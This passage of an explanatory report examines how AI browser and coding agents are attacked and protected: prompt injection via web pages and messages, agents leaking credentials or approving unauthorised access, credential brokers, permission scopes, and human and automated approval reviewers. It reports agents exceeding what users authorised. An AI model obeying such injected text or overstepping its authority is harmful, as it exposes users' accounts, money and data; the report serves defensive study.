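- **Reverse context in:** something in the chat changes the user's state on a website, for example by logging them in.
- **Context out:** data from the chat leaves in a request to the outside.

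With injection alone, the testers made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. By adding reverse context in, they made an agent silently log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then type something private. Stealing the developer's bank balance through a shop's page would take injection, context in and context out. The testers carried out a theft of this kind, taking data from a site where the user was logged in. It worked because the agents' requests automatically carried the user's cookies.

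Trail of Bits didn't name the products, because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Outsiders therefore can't check which of these flaws still exist.

It mainly recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents by keeping a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. The agent may contact any site if the list is empty, and only the listed site if the list has one origin. If the list has two or more origins, the agent may not contact any site, because nobody can tell which origin's content influenced the model.

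This rule would protect the bank from the shop, but it would also block useful tasks. If the developer asked her agent to compare two shops and order from the cheaper one, it couldn't place the order. The rule also wouldn't stop another of Trail of Bits' attacks, in which a direct message on Instagram led an agent to reveal the user's contacts and snippets of other messages. The hostile message and the private ones all came from instagram.com, so the agent could still have sent the data back through Instagram's own chat.

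### Chrome's design

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's looser rule, under which an agent can work across several sites if they are relevant to the task.

For each task, Chrome is meant to keep two sets of origins. The agent can read pages from origins in the readable set, and can also click and type on those in the writable set. If the developer asks for printer ink, a review site might be readable and the shop writable, while her bank is in neither set. Chrome would not send the model the contents of a frame from an origin in neither set.

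The model that plans the work can propose a new origin, but a separate gate decides whether that origin is relevant. The gate doesn't see web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. The gate also checks any new origin that a page tries to send the agent to. Web addresses can carry stolen data, because a thief's server records every address that a browser requests from it. Chrome therefore limits model-written addresses to known public ones.

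Another model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out. It sees only metadata about the proposed action and judges whether the action serves the user's goal. If it vetoes the action, the planner has to try something else, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user. (Google partly based the critic on CaMeL, a research design for controlling what untrusted data can influence.)

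Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm some steps. It asks before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before the agent signs in with Google Password Manager, which does not give the model the stored passwords. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause", which is a weaker promise because Chrome has to recognise the action first.

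| Part of the design | What it protects for the developer | What it leaves exposed on an allowed site |
|---|---|---|
| Readable set | Private data on unrelated sites, such as her bank balance | Everything the agent can read there |
| Writable set | Her accounts on unrelated sites | Anything her login lets the agent do there |
| Gate on new origins | Unrelated accounts, when a page tries to send the agent to them | The whole account, if the gate wrongly lets the site in |
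| Critic | Allowed accounts, against actions that don't fit her request | Harmful actions that look like part of the task |
| Confirmation for payments and messages | Money and reputation | Actions Chrome fails to recognise, or that she approves without checking |
| Confirmation for password-manager sign-in | Stored passwords, and accounts she is logged out of | Accounts where she is already logged in |

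Chrome's first version tracked only writable origins, which may be why the Washington researchers, testing a few weeks later, found that Gemini could read frames from other sites. In August, Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still described the origin limits, the critic and the approvals as Chrome's design, but did not separate readable origins from writable ones.

The origin sets do the most to keep the bank apart from the shop, because they restrict the agent even after a page has fooled the planner. They do little to protect the developer's webmail, where a stranger's email and a client's contract have the same origin. Once she lets the agent into her mailbox, only the critic, Chrome's scanner for prompt injections and the confirmation can stop the stranger's email from making the agent leak the contract. If she has asked the agent to answer her clients, sending the contract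 to somebody who claims to be a client would fit the task. She would probably catch this at the confirmation if she looked at the address.

### Logged-out mode and Watch Mode

OpenAI gave Atlas users a simpler way to protect their accounts. In logged-out mode, the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies, so it wasn't logged in to any site. A hostile page could still mislead the agent about hotel prices, but it couldn't use the agent to get into the user's bank account or mailbox. This mode protected accounts better than any of Chrome's checks, but it ruled out every task that needed an account.

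OpenAI added Watch Mode for logged-in work on sensitive sites. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains that the agent pauses if the user leaves the tab. The agent also asked for confirmation before steps such as purchases. Watch Mode depends on the user noticing a bad action in time to stop it, because unlike logged-out mode, it doesn't reduce what the agent can do.

When Atlas launched in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. He said that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was safer than asking it to review all of a user's email and do whatever was needed. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, praised logged-out mode but objected that logged-in mode leaves security decisions to users, which he called "an unfair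 burden to place on almost any user."

Willison is right, because to follow Stuckey's advice the developer would have to judge both whether a site is trustworthy and whether strangers can post text on it. GitHub is very trusted by most standards, but anyone can write an issue there. Willison also tried Watch Mode on GitHub and on a banking site, and in both cases the agent kept working after he switched to another application. This was one person's test in the product's first days, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since.

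OpenAI has discontinued Atlas. It announced the decision on 9 July 2026, according to Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026), and set 9 August as the browser's last day in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. OpenAI directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. In its notice, it promises "account login support" in the new products but doesn't mention logged-out mode.

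In September 2026, after Atlas had ended, OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent still listed a "watch mode" for certain sites, along with confirmations for high-impact actions. The same page warns about the risks of signing the agent in to websites. Users can still get much of the benefit of logged-out mode by not signing it in. For an agent that runs in the user's own browser, a separate browser profile with no saved logins should provide much the same benefit.

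### How often attacks on browser agents succeed

Published rates for 2026 run from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the defences around it and what the attacker tries.

The lowest attack success rate is Anthropic's July result for Claude Opus 5, with no successes in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, and real attackers will look for attacks it didn't include. Anthropic has also released newer models since then.

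An attack's chance of success depends on how many times the attacker can try, as well as on the model. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. VentureBeat reports higher success rates for Opus 4.6 in a test on a graphical interface that was not specific to browsers. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. Someone who can post hundreds of comments or reviews can make that many attempts.

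At the other extreme, the attack in Hossen's October 2026 test succeeded in all 73 runs. Hossen built agents from an open-source browser framework, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and put a two-sentence note on a page the agent had to read. In one scenario, the user wanted only a summary of the page, and the note said that a pending access request was holding up the work. The agent approved the request, which gave an outside program access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the agent registered an address where the service would send the account's future billing events. When the note was harmless, the agent took neither action in any of 92 runs.

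These attacks took very little effort, because the note was fixed and included no instruction to ignore the agent's task. They may have worked so well because a model trained to spot hijacking can still mistake an ordinary-looking instruction for part of the job. In the billing scenario, the user had even asked the agent to complete whatever setup tasks the page listed. The conditions also favoured the attacker. Neither model was among the strongest available by October, the agents had none of a commercial browser's safeguards, and the test service never required a password or a second confirmation.

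Hossen then added a written rule that only the user's task could authorise an approval. With Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 attacks on the access request still succeeded. Under the same rule, only 1 in 10 had succeeded on an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the parties and used more technical wording. A user would hardly notice the change in wording, yet it made the defence look far better than it was, which is a good reason to distrust any single attack rate.

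A check outside the model did much better. Before the agent started, Hossen gave the service a fixed list of exactly what the user's task authorised. In 70 further attack runs, the agents sent the forbidden request every time, and the service rejected all 70. It also accepted the request in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. This would protect the developer only if her bank and mail provider accepted such a list from her agent's software, and if someone wrote the list correctly for each task.

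## Can an agent use a credential without being able to read it?

An agent can use a credential it can't read if a program outside the sandbox adds it to the agent's requests. This makes the credential much harder to steal, but it does little to prevent misuse, because the agent can still send the requests.

### What agents do with secrets they can read

In an experiment published in April 2026, researchers at Okta set up a mock website for a pie business and told an OpenClaw agent to fill in the inquiry form. In the email address box, the agent entered its whole store of credentials, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub access token. Kirk and Daly (2026) write in *Phishing the agent* that nobody had asked the agent for these credentials.

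The agent was running on dolphin-mistral:7b, a small model designed to work without the usual safeguards. Its standing instructions also mentioned its tool for managing credentials. Kirk and Daly describe one leak of this kind and give no rate, so the test is little evidence of how often a leading model would make the same mistake.

Stronger models also revealed secrets in Okta's tests, but the attacker had more power. In one test, the researchers assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account a user relied on to control an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had full access to the user's computer, including Apple's password store. It displayed a login token in a terminal window instead of the chat. After a restart erased its record of this, it sent the attacker a screenshot that included the token. The agent had little chance of telling the attacker from the user, because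 the messages came from the user's account.

Kirk and Daly also conclude that an agent can't expose a secret it never received. But an agent without any secrets can't log in to anything.

### How a credential broker handles a request

A credential broker solves this by keeping the secret outside the sandbox and adding it to approved requests. Claude Code has a broker built in, and Anthropic calls the feature masking. Suppose the freelance developer keeps her code-hosting token in an environment variable, a named value that programs receive when they start. She marks the variable as masked and lists api.github.com as the only host that may receive the token. When the agent runs a command that logs in to GitHub, the request goes through these steps:

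1. Claude Code starts the command with a placeholder where the token would be.
2. The command puts the placeholder in its request and sends the request towards api.github.com.
3. The request leaves the sandbox and reaches the proxy, which checks the host against the allowlist.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, finds the placeholder, confirms that this token may go to this host, and substitutes the real token.
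5. The proxy encrypts the request again and forwards it to GitHub, which treats it as an ordinary login.

If malicious code sends the placeholder to a thief, the thief gets a string that works nowhere else.

The fourth step requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic. Without it, the placeholder goes to GitHub unchanged and the login fails, but this doesn't expose the token.

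If the developer doesn't list the hosts for her token, the proxy will add it to requests for every host on the allowlist. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* uses Postman Echo, a test service that sends back whatever it receives, to show that a different broker substitutes the real credential into requests. The reply contained that credential, so an agent could read a secret its broker had hidden in the same way. The developer should therefore list only the hosts that need her token. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's own settings files, so a malicious project can't add a host to her list.

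Masking a file is more complicated, because a settings file often contains both a secret and other values that a program needs. The user can write a pattern that matches the secret. The table shows how the result depends on the operating system under Claude Code's default file restrictions.

| Situation | Linux, including Linux inside Windows | macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Masked environment variable | Commands see a placeholder | Commands see a placeholder |
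| Masked file | Commands see a copy with a placeholder | Commands can't read the file |
| Masked file in which the pattern finds nothing | Commands can read the real file | Commands can't read the file |

The Linux default in the last row is a poor one for a security feature, because the pattern may miss a secret that is in the file, for example after an update changes the file's format. Anthropic's reason for the default is that the credential may legitimately be absent, leaving nothing to hide. Users can tell Claude Code to block the file when the pattern finds no match, and Anthropic recommends this if the secret might be present.

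Like the sandbox's other rules, masking doesn't apply to Claude's file-reading tool.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* gives similar advice to people who build their own agents. It recommends a broker and warns that a secrets manager (a secure store for credentials) isn't enough if the developer then copies the secret into the agent's environment, where code written by the agent can read it. One key stays readable in OpenAI's design because the environment needs it to connect to OpenAI's service. That key can only make the connection, and OpenAI tells developers to keep their more powerful application key outside the environment.

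### A test of one broker

In September 2026, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*). Code in the sandbox logged in to GitHub, although the researchers found no token in its environment variables, the requests it prepared or the usual credential file locations. Three echo services received no token because the broker would send it only to GitHub's address. All 16 security checks matched the researchers' predictions.

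This is decent evidence that the design works in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence that the design would stop a determined attacker, since the researchers didn't test redirected requests or an approved service that had been compromised.

The researchers also used their own judgment to score several risks out of 25, before and after adding the broker. The risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The risk from a token with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a broker doesn't change what the token allows.

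### What this means for the developer's code

If a broker holds the token, an attacker who injects instructions into the developer's agent can't copy the token to sell it or use it from another computer. The attacker can still make the agent push (upload) code to a client's project if the token's scope allows that. The broker adds the token to this request as it would to any other, and GitHub records the change as coming from the developer's account.

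*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a broker for healthcare agents that also limits the number and size of their requests. These limits could slow the theft of a large database, but they might not stop a harmful change to a program, which may be only a few lines long.

Misuse can also give an attacker access that outlasts the token. If the token lets the agent add SSH keys to the developer's GitHub account, an attacker could have the agent add one of theirs. The attacker could then log in even after the developer had stopped the agent and cancelled the token. A token that can't change account settings would prevent this.

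Her mailbox may already have much the same protection as a brokered token. Anthropic describes tools that run outside the agent's boundary and make authenticated requests for it, so the agent sees only the tool. An email connector built this way keeps the mailbox token from the agent, but the agent can still use the connector to forward a client's contract to a stranger.

### Tokens that expire quickly

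Another approach is to give the agent a real credential that soon expires. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, March 2026), a draft specification, proposes a broker that keeps the long-lived credentials and issues short-lived, narrowly scoped ones to agents.

Short-lived tokens would limit some thefts considerably. If the tokens taken in the Nx theft had expired after an hour, the attackers who used them three weeks later would have failed. But malware can use a token as soon as it copies it, and an hour is long enough to download a private project.

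agentgateway (2026), a project that makes a proxy for agents, objects that a short-lived token is still a reusable secret in the agent's memory. It prefers the arrangement in which the agent never receives a credential. The project has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the objection is sound.

A service could reduce the problem by checking who presents the token. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker that ties each token to the identity of one running agent, so a copy is useless to anyone else. This works only if the receiving service, or a broker in front of it, checks that identity. According to agentgateway, GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and the great majority of access tokens for online services have no such check.

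Token expiry does very little to prevent misuse while the agent is working, because a deceived agent can use the current token and then obtain the next one. It helps more after the job ends. An agent that the developer forgot about a month ago can't push code with a token that expired the same day, unless it can still get a new one.

### Sessions that work on only one device

Device Bound Session Credentials, a feature of Google's Chrome browser, protects the developer's session cookies by tying each session to her computer.

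When a user logs in to a site that supports the feature, Chrome creates a private key and a matching public key. The private key stays inside a security chip, and the site keeps the public key. The site then issues short-lived cookies. To get a new one, Chrome has to prove that it has access to the private key by signing a challenge from the site. The site checks the signature with the public key.

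Malware can still copy the cookie, but it can't copy the private key out of the chip. The stolen cookie soon expires, and the thief can't renew it on another computer without the key. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports that Google has seen a "significant reduction" in session theft where it uses the feature, but gives no figures.

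The protection is weaker if malware stays on the laptop, because the malware can copy each new cookie or act through the browser. The protection also doesn't stop a browser agent from misusing an account. The agent works in the browser that has access to the key, so Chrome renews the session for the agent as it would for her. If a web page tricks the agent into ordering goods for a stranger, the shop receives the order through a valid session on the right computer.

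Availability is still patchy. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that the feature was generally available in Chrome on Windows and on by default for users of Workspace, Google's office software. In August, TechSpot's *Chrome's new security feature could make stolen session cookies virtually useless* reported that some Mac users had it too. In November, Zorz's *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews* (2026) quoted Vercel's technology chief as saying that only Chrome on Windows and Mac supported it. On a computer without suitable hardware, the site falls back to ordinary cookies.

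Each website also has to add support. Report URI, a web security service, offers the feature at every login and believes it was among the first to do so outside Google. The work took just under four months. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (Helme, 2026) reports that 67.7% of active sessions were tied to a device three weeks after the full launch. Most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, so a typical shop or bank would probably see a different share. Vercel is adding support slowly because of special cases, such as outside apps that connect to its users' accounts.

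*Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) proposes protecting against theft by giving agents their own hardware-held keys, with a separate key for each service. To address misuse, it would also let a person approve individual actions from another device. Services would have to adopt the design, though, and the developer can't yet count on her code host or bank to accept it.

### Card numbers with limits

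Payment companies can issue card numbers that are worth little to a thief. *Giving agents the ability to pay* introduces a version of Stripe's Link wallet for agents. The agent asks to spend a particular amount at a particular seller. If the customer approves, Link issues a credential that works for one purchase, so the agent never receives the customer's real card or bank details.

According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the service is open to customers in the United States and Canada, who can buy from sellers in other countries. Link cancels a request if the customer doesn't respond within ten minutes, and it may restrict some kinds of goods. Privacy.com offers single-use card numbers and reusable ones that work only at one merchant or in one category of shop. Its *Virtual Cards* page also advertises a connection for AI agents.

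A thief who steals a single-use card number after the purchase can't buy anything with it. A thief could still use a stolen card number that is locked to one shop, but only at that shop.

A deceived agent can still ask to pay a fraudulent seller, and the customer has to notice the fraud before approving the payment. It can also enter the wrong delivery address for an order from the right seller. A customer who approves $80 at a familiar shop may not think to check the address.

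An agent can exceed its authority without any deception. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier, and an agent that finds a cheaper quote from a different seller. Paying the new seller would stay within the spending limit but fall outside the approval. A card locked to the original supplier would block that payment, but one with only a spending limit would allow it.

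These cards are spreading quickly among businesses. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) lists Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate among the companies that provide them for agents. Whether a consumer's agent can pay by card depends partly on the consumer's bank. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks purchases when a customer has given an agent the card number, while agents already use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Purchases with Stripe's one-time cards go through, but merchants complain that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

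A limited card would not protect the freelance developer if the shop already had her ordinary card on file, because her agent could use the saved one. She would have to delete that card from the shop account first, and she would still need some other protection for transfers from her bank.

### What it costs to hide a credential

A broker that serves many agents is a valuable target because an attacker who breaks into it may get all the credentials it holds, although Anthropic counts keeping them in one place, instead of distributing them to every agent, as an advantage. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. The company detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their applications, and advised those affected to replace them. The disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret.

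A broker that decrypts traffic can also read everything else in the requests. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines a similar risk in services that pass requests from agents to AI models. Such a service can read the prompts, replies and tool results in plain text, and the agent can't tell if the service has altered a reply. Claude Code's proxy runs on the developer's laptop, so she doesn't have to trust another company with her GitHub traffic. But malware outside the sandbox could steal the token from wherever she stores it. Docker can reduce that risk by storing only a reference to the token and fetching the token itself from a password manager when its proxy needs it.

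Some tools stop working. For example, GitHub's command-line program may reject the sandbox's encrypted connections on a Mac. Anthropic suggests running such programs outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access and stored credentials. A Mac user who does this loses the protection for one of the programs most likely to need a GitHub token.

Requests to Amazon's cloud service cause another problem, because the program uses the secret to sign the request instead of sending the secret. Claude Code's proxy can usually replace the signature with a correct one, but some requests, such as streaming uploads, fail because it can't. A tool that makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox avoids the need to decrypt traffic, but someone has to build or install one for each service.

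Even a broker that supports a service needs the right settings. Kenney and colleagues couldn't get data from an economic statistics service because their broker put the key in a request header, while the service expected it as a parameter in the web address. The key stayed secret, but a user in a hurry might get around such a failure by pasting the key into the chat, where the agent could read it.

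## How narrow can an agent's permissions be made?

Permissions can be fairly narrow for code and money, but not for email. The freelance developer may be able to limit her agent to one client's project, and she can give it a card with a spending limit, but she can't set Gmail to let the agent email only five people. A credential broker doesn't change what her tokens allow. Tachyon's case for finer permissions depends on services offering them. Where they don't, she has to approve actions one at a time or have another model approve them.

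### What Gmail, GitHub and Stripe offer

Suppose a user wants her agent to reply to five clients, fix bugs in one client's project for a month, and spend up to $30 a day at one shop.

Google's list of Gmail scopes includes one that lets an app send mail without reading any and another that lets it read without sending. But every scope that covers drafts also covers sending, so she can't let the agent write drafts without also letting it send mail. No scope limits mail to particular recipients or caps the number of messages. The agent also has to read clients' messages to answer them, so letting it reply to five people means letting it read the whole mailbox, including password-reset links, and write to anyone.

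Gmail's limits on deletion are only slightly better. The "modify" scope doesn't let an app delete messages permanently, so Yue's emails would have been recoverable, but an agent could still move hundreds of them to the trash. A metadata scope lets an app read labels and headers but not message text, which is enough for some kinds of sorting and keeps password reset links hidden.

GitHub's permissions are much finer. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the owner of a "fine-grained" token can limit it to chosen projects, grant read or write access separately for code, issues and other resources, and set an expiry date. An agent can't use a token that covers only a client's private project to copy the code into a public one. Adding SSH keys to the account needs a separate permission, so a deceived agent couldn't use this token to give an attacker lasting access.

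This may not work for a freelancer, because fine-grained tokens don't yet support contributions by outside collaborators, people an organisation lets into a project without making them members. If a client has added her this way, she needs a "classic" token, which can access every project she can. GitHub says it is working to add this support.

For the shop, she would need a card with limits. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes virtual cards that a business can give its agents, with limits on the amount, frequency and category of seller. The daily limit is easy to set, but restricting the card to a single shop is harder because Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* still listed limits by individual merchant as a private preview in May. A business can instead use its own software to approve or decline each purchase. Stripe sends the software the seller's name before the purchase and applies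 the card's default rules if it gets no answer within two seconds.

Even the amount limit isn't exact. Stripe can take up to 30 seconds to add a purchase to the running total, and a tip or fee added later can push spending over the limit. A $30 daily limit also allows about $900 a month if nobody looks at the statement, so she should set a monthly limit too.

| Limit she might want | Gmail scopes | GitHub fine-grained token | Stripe card for an agent |
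|---|---|---|---|
| Reading without changing anything | Yes | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| Preparing an action without completing it | No, drafting includes sending | Partly, through the project's own rules on branches | Yes, if the business checks each purchase |
| Only certain people, projects or shops | No | Yes, chosen projects | By category, with single shops in preview |
| A limit on amount or rate | No | No | Yes |
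| An end date | No | Yes | Yes, with a single-use card |

### Who could build the missing limits

Google could add a scope for named recipients. Until it does, the developer of an email connector could enforce the same limit. The connector would hold the broad Gmail token outside the sandbox, show the agent only messages from the five clients, and check the address fields of every outgoing message against the same list. It could also let the agent draft messages but not send them, which Gmail's own scopes can't do. She would then have to trust the connector's code, and the limits wouldn't apply if the agent got the token some other way.

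A list of approved recipients would have stopped both leaks in Varonis's tests, because the requests came from outside addresses. It wouldn't stop the agent from sending false bank details to a real client. A limit on the number of messages would help against spam but wouldn't prevent the theft of a contract, which takes only one message.

### A separate account for the agent

If a service can't restrict a token's permissions, the developer may be able to restrict the account it belongs to. GitHub's classic token can do no more than its owner can. If her agent had its own GitHub account and a client gave that account access to one project, even a classic token would reach only that project and public ones. The agent's changes would appear under its own name, and she could revoke its access without changing her own login. But every client would have to agree to give the agent's account access.

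Giving the agent a separate email address protects the user's mailbox, but the agent then can't read her old mail or continue a conversation from the address her client knows. A client who receives an invoice from an unfamiliar address should probably suspect fraud. The agent can still write drafts and send them to her to copy.

A separate card with a small balance limits how much money the agent can lose. But an agent with only that card couldn't return something the user had ordered from their own shop account, or cancel a subscription there.

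Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user, and suspects the answer is a mixture. In Cowork, the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's own token. Stripe lets businesses mark a key as belonging to an agent and treats that key as a separate actor from the account's administrator. Stripe doesn't let users approve their own requests, so this separation allows a sole trader to approve the agent's.

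### Which standards are in use

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, specifies how an app obtains a scope (a named permission), but each service decides which scopes to offer. A 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an app request permission for something as specific as one payment of a stated amount to a stated payee, but none of Gmail's scopes is that specific.

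Payment companies have gone further. Stripe can turn an agent's card into a Shared Payment Token that works for a particular seller, and Visa and Mastercard can issue their own agent tokens from the same card. Stripe also supports two protocols, MPP and UCP, that let an agent pay a seller's software directly. Stripe's agent cards are already on offer, though businesses have to apply for them. Payments are probably ahead of email because companies already set limits on employees' cards.

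Standards for agent identity are less advanced. The broker design CB4A and *Agent Authenticator* are still proposals. The US standards agency NIST has a project on agent identity and authorisation, and Anthropic is still calling for common identity standards.

### Do people read approval prompts?

When a service's permissions can't be set narrowly enough, the usual substitute is to ask the user to approve the agent's actions. Sandboxes reduce these requests by letting commands inside their boundary run without approval. Anthropic found that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, but this figure doesn't show whether users judge the remaining prompts any better.

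The newest data suggests that people judge permission prompts badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are probably harmless, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do push back when they can evaluate what they see. Many users also avoid prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking.

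Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and approved or rejected Claude's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is good evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people probably do somewhat better on their own machines. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing the prompts.

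Permission prompts may fail partly because users can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of the command's effect on files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever is in the script to run.

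Asking people to approve more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and finds that the safest policy sends people only some of the risky actions. This result comes from a model of fatigue, not an experiment on people, but Anthropic's study suggests the same. Attackers could also exploit reviewers' limited attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

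### Automatic reviewers

Claude Code and Codex can now send these decisions to another model. Claude Code's version, auto mode, is the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed rules that let Claude read files and edit the project without review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, such as an email connector, normally go to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the results because they may contain injected instructions. The classifier first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower check on only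 the actions the first one flagged.

If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

Codex's reviewer has a narrower job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes it as a separate agent that judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, the sandbox handled 9,280 and the reviewer received the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the denied actions, and three reached a person.

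Both companies have published error rates. "Overeager" actions are ones in which the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised.

| Reviewer | Acceptable actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Attacks or data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 17% of 52 real cases | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic thefts |
| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of requests that users had approved | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 0.7% of synthetic injections |

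The companies used different tests, so the table can't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses, too few for a precise estimate. Codex's 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of attack, and it rises to 9.8% when the test includes destructive deletion and tampering. OpenAI says most of the extra misses weren't serious enough to block.

Anthropic found that when its classifier missed an overeager action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting a project's history.

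Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. That gain hardly justifies having 1,053 people review commands. The case for automatic review of routine shell commands is strong.

The benefit of automated permission review against prompt injection is harder to measure. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate was only 0.09% with permission checks bypassed, so the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Auto-review had a larger effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

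A reviewer can also protect only against what it is shown. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex runs actions already allowed inside the sandbox without further review. If the developer has allowed github.com, a script that uploads her files there may never reach the reviewer. Claude Code's classifier checks whether code is going to a public or private project, which addresses one of the leaks that would remain if GitHub access were tied to the user's own account. But the classifier isn't shown the emails the agent has read, so it can't tell whether an unfamiliar address came from a client or a thief.

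### Should prompts describe commands or consequences?

The best argument for asking users to approve commands is that software can check the exact command before it runs. Engineers can also write precise rules about which commands need approval. OpenAI (2026) lets its employees' agents view proposed code changes through GitHub's command-line program without approval, while other commands in that program can still require it.

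Users, however, care about consequences. The developer may not know what a long shell command does, but she knows whether she wants to send a contract to a stranger. Software first has to work out the consequence. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that used a model to sort tools into categories such as spending, sending and deleting. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. The test used ordinary tool descriptions, so a malicious tool with a misleading description might do more damage.

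Yan also tested whether people make good decisions when the consequences are clear. In a simulation, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language. One group reviewed every action and blocked about 60% of the overreaching ones. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged, and blocked 54%.

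The third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of consequence, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked only 40% of the overreach. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

The studies are too different to credit plain language for the gap between the first group's 60% and the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, and the overreach included things some people might want, such as a $12 insurance policy. Yan also recruited extra people for the third group after the initial random assignment, and the difference between the second and third groups wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

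The results still suggest that better wording isn't enough. A rule protects people from hasty approvals only if they use it to decide something in advance, and most of Yan's participants didn't want to do that.

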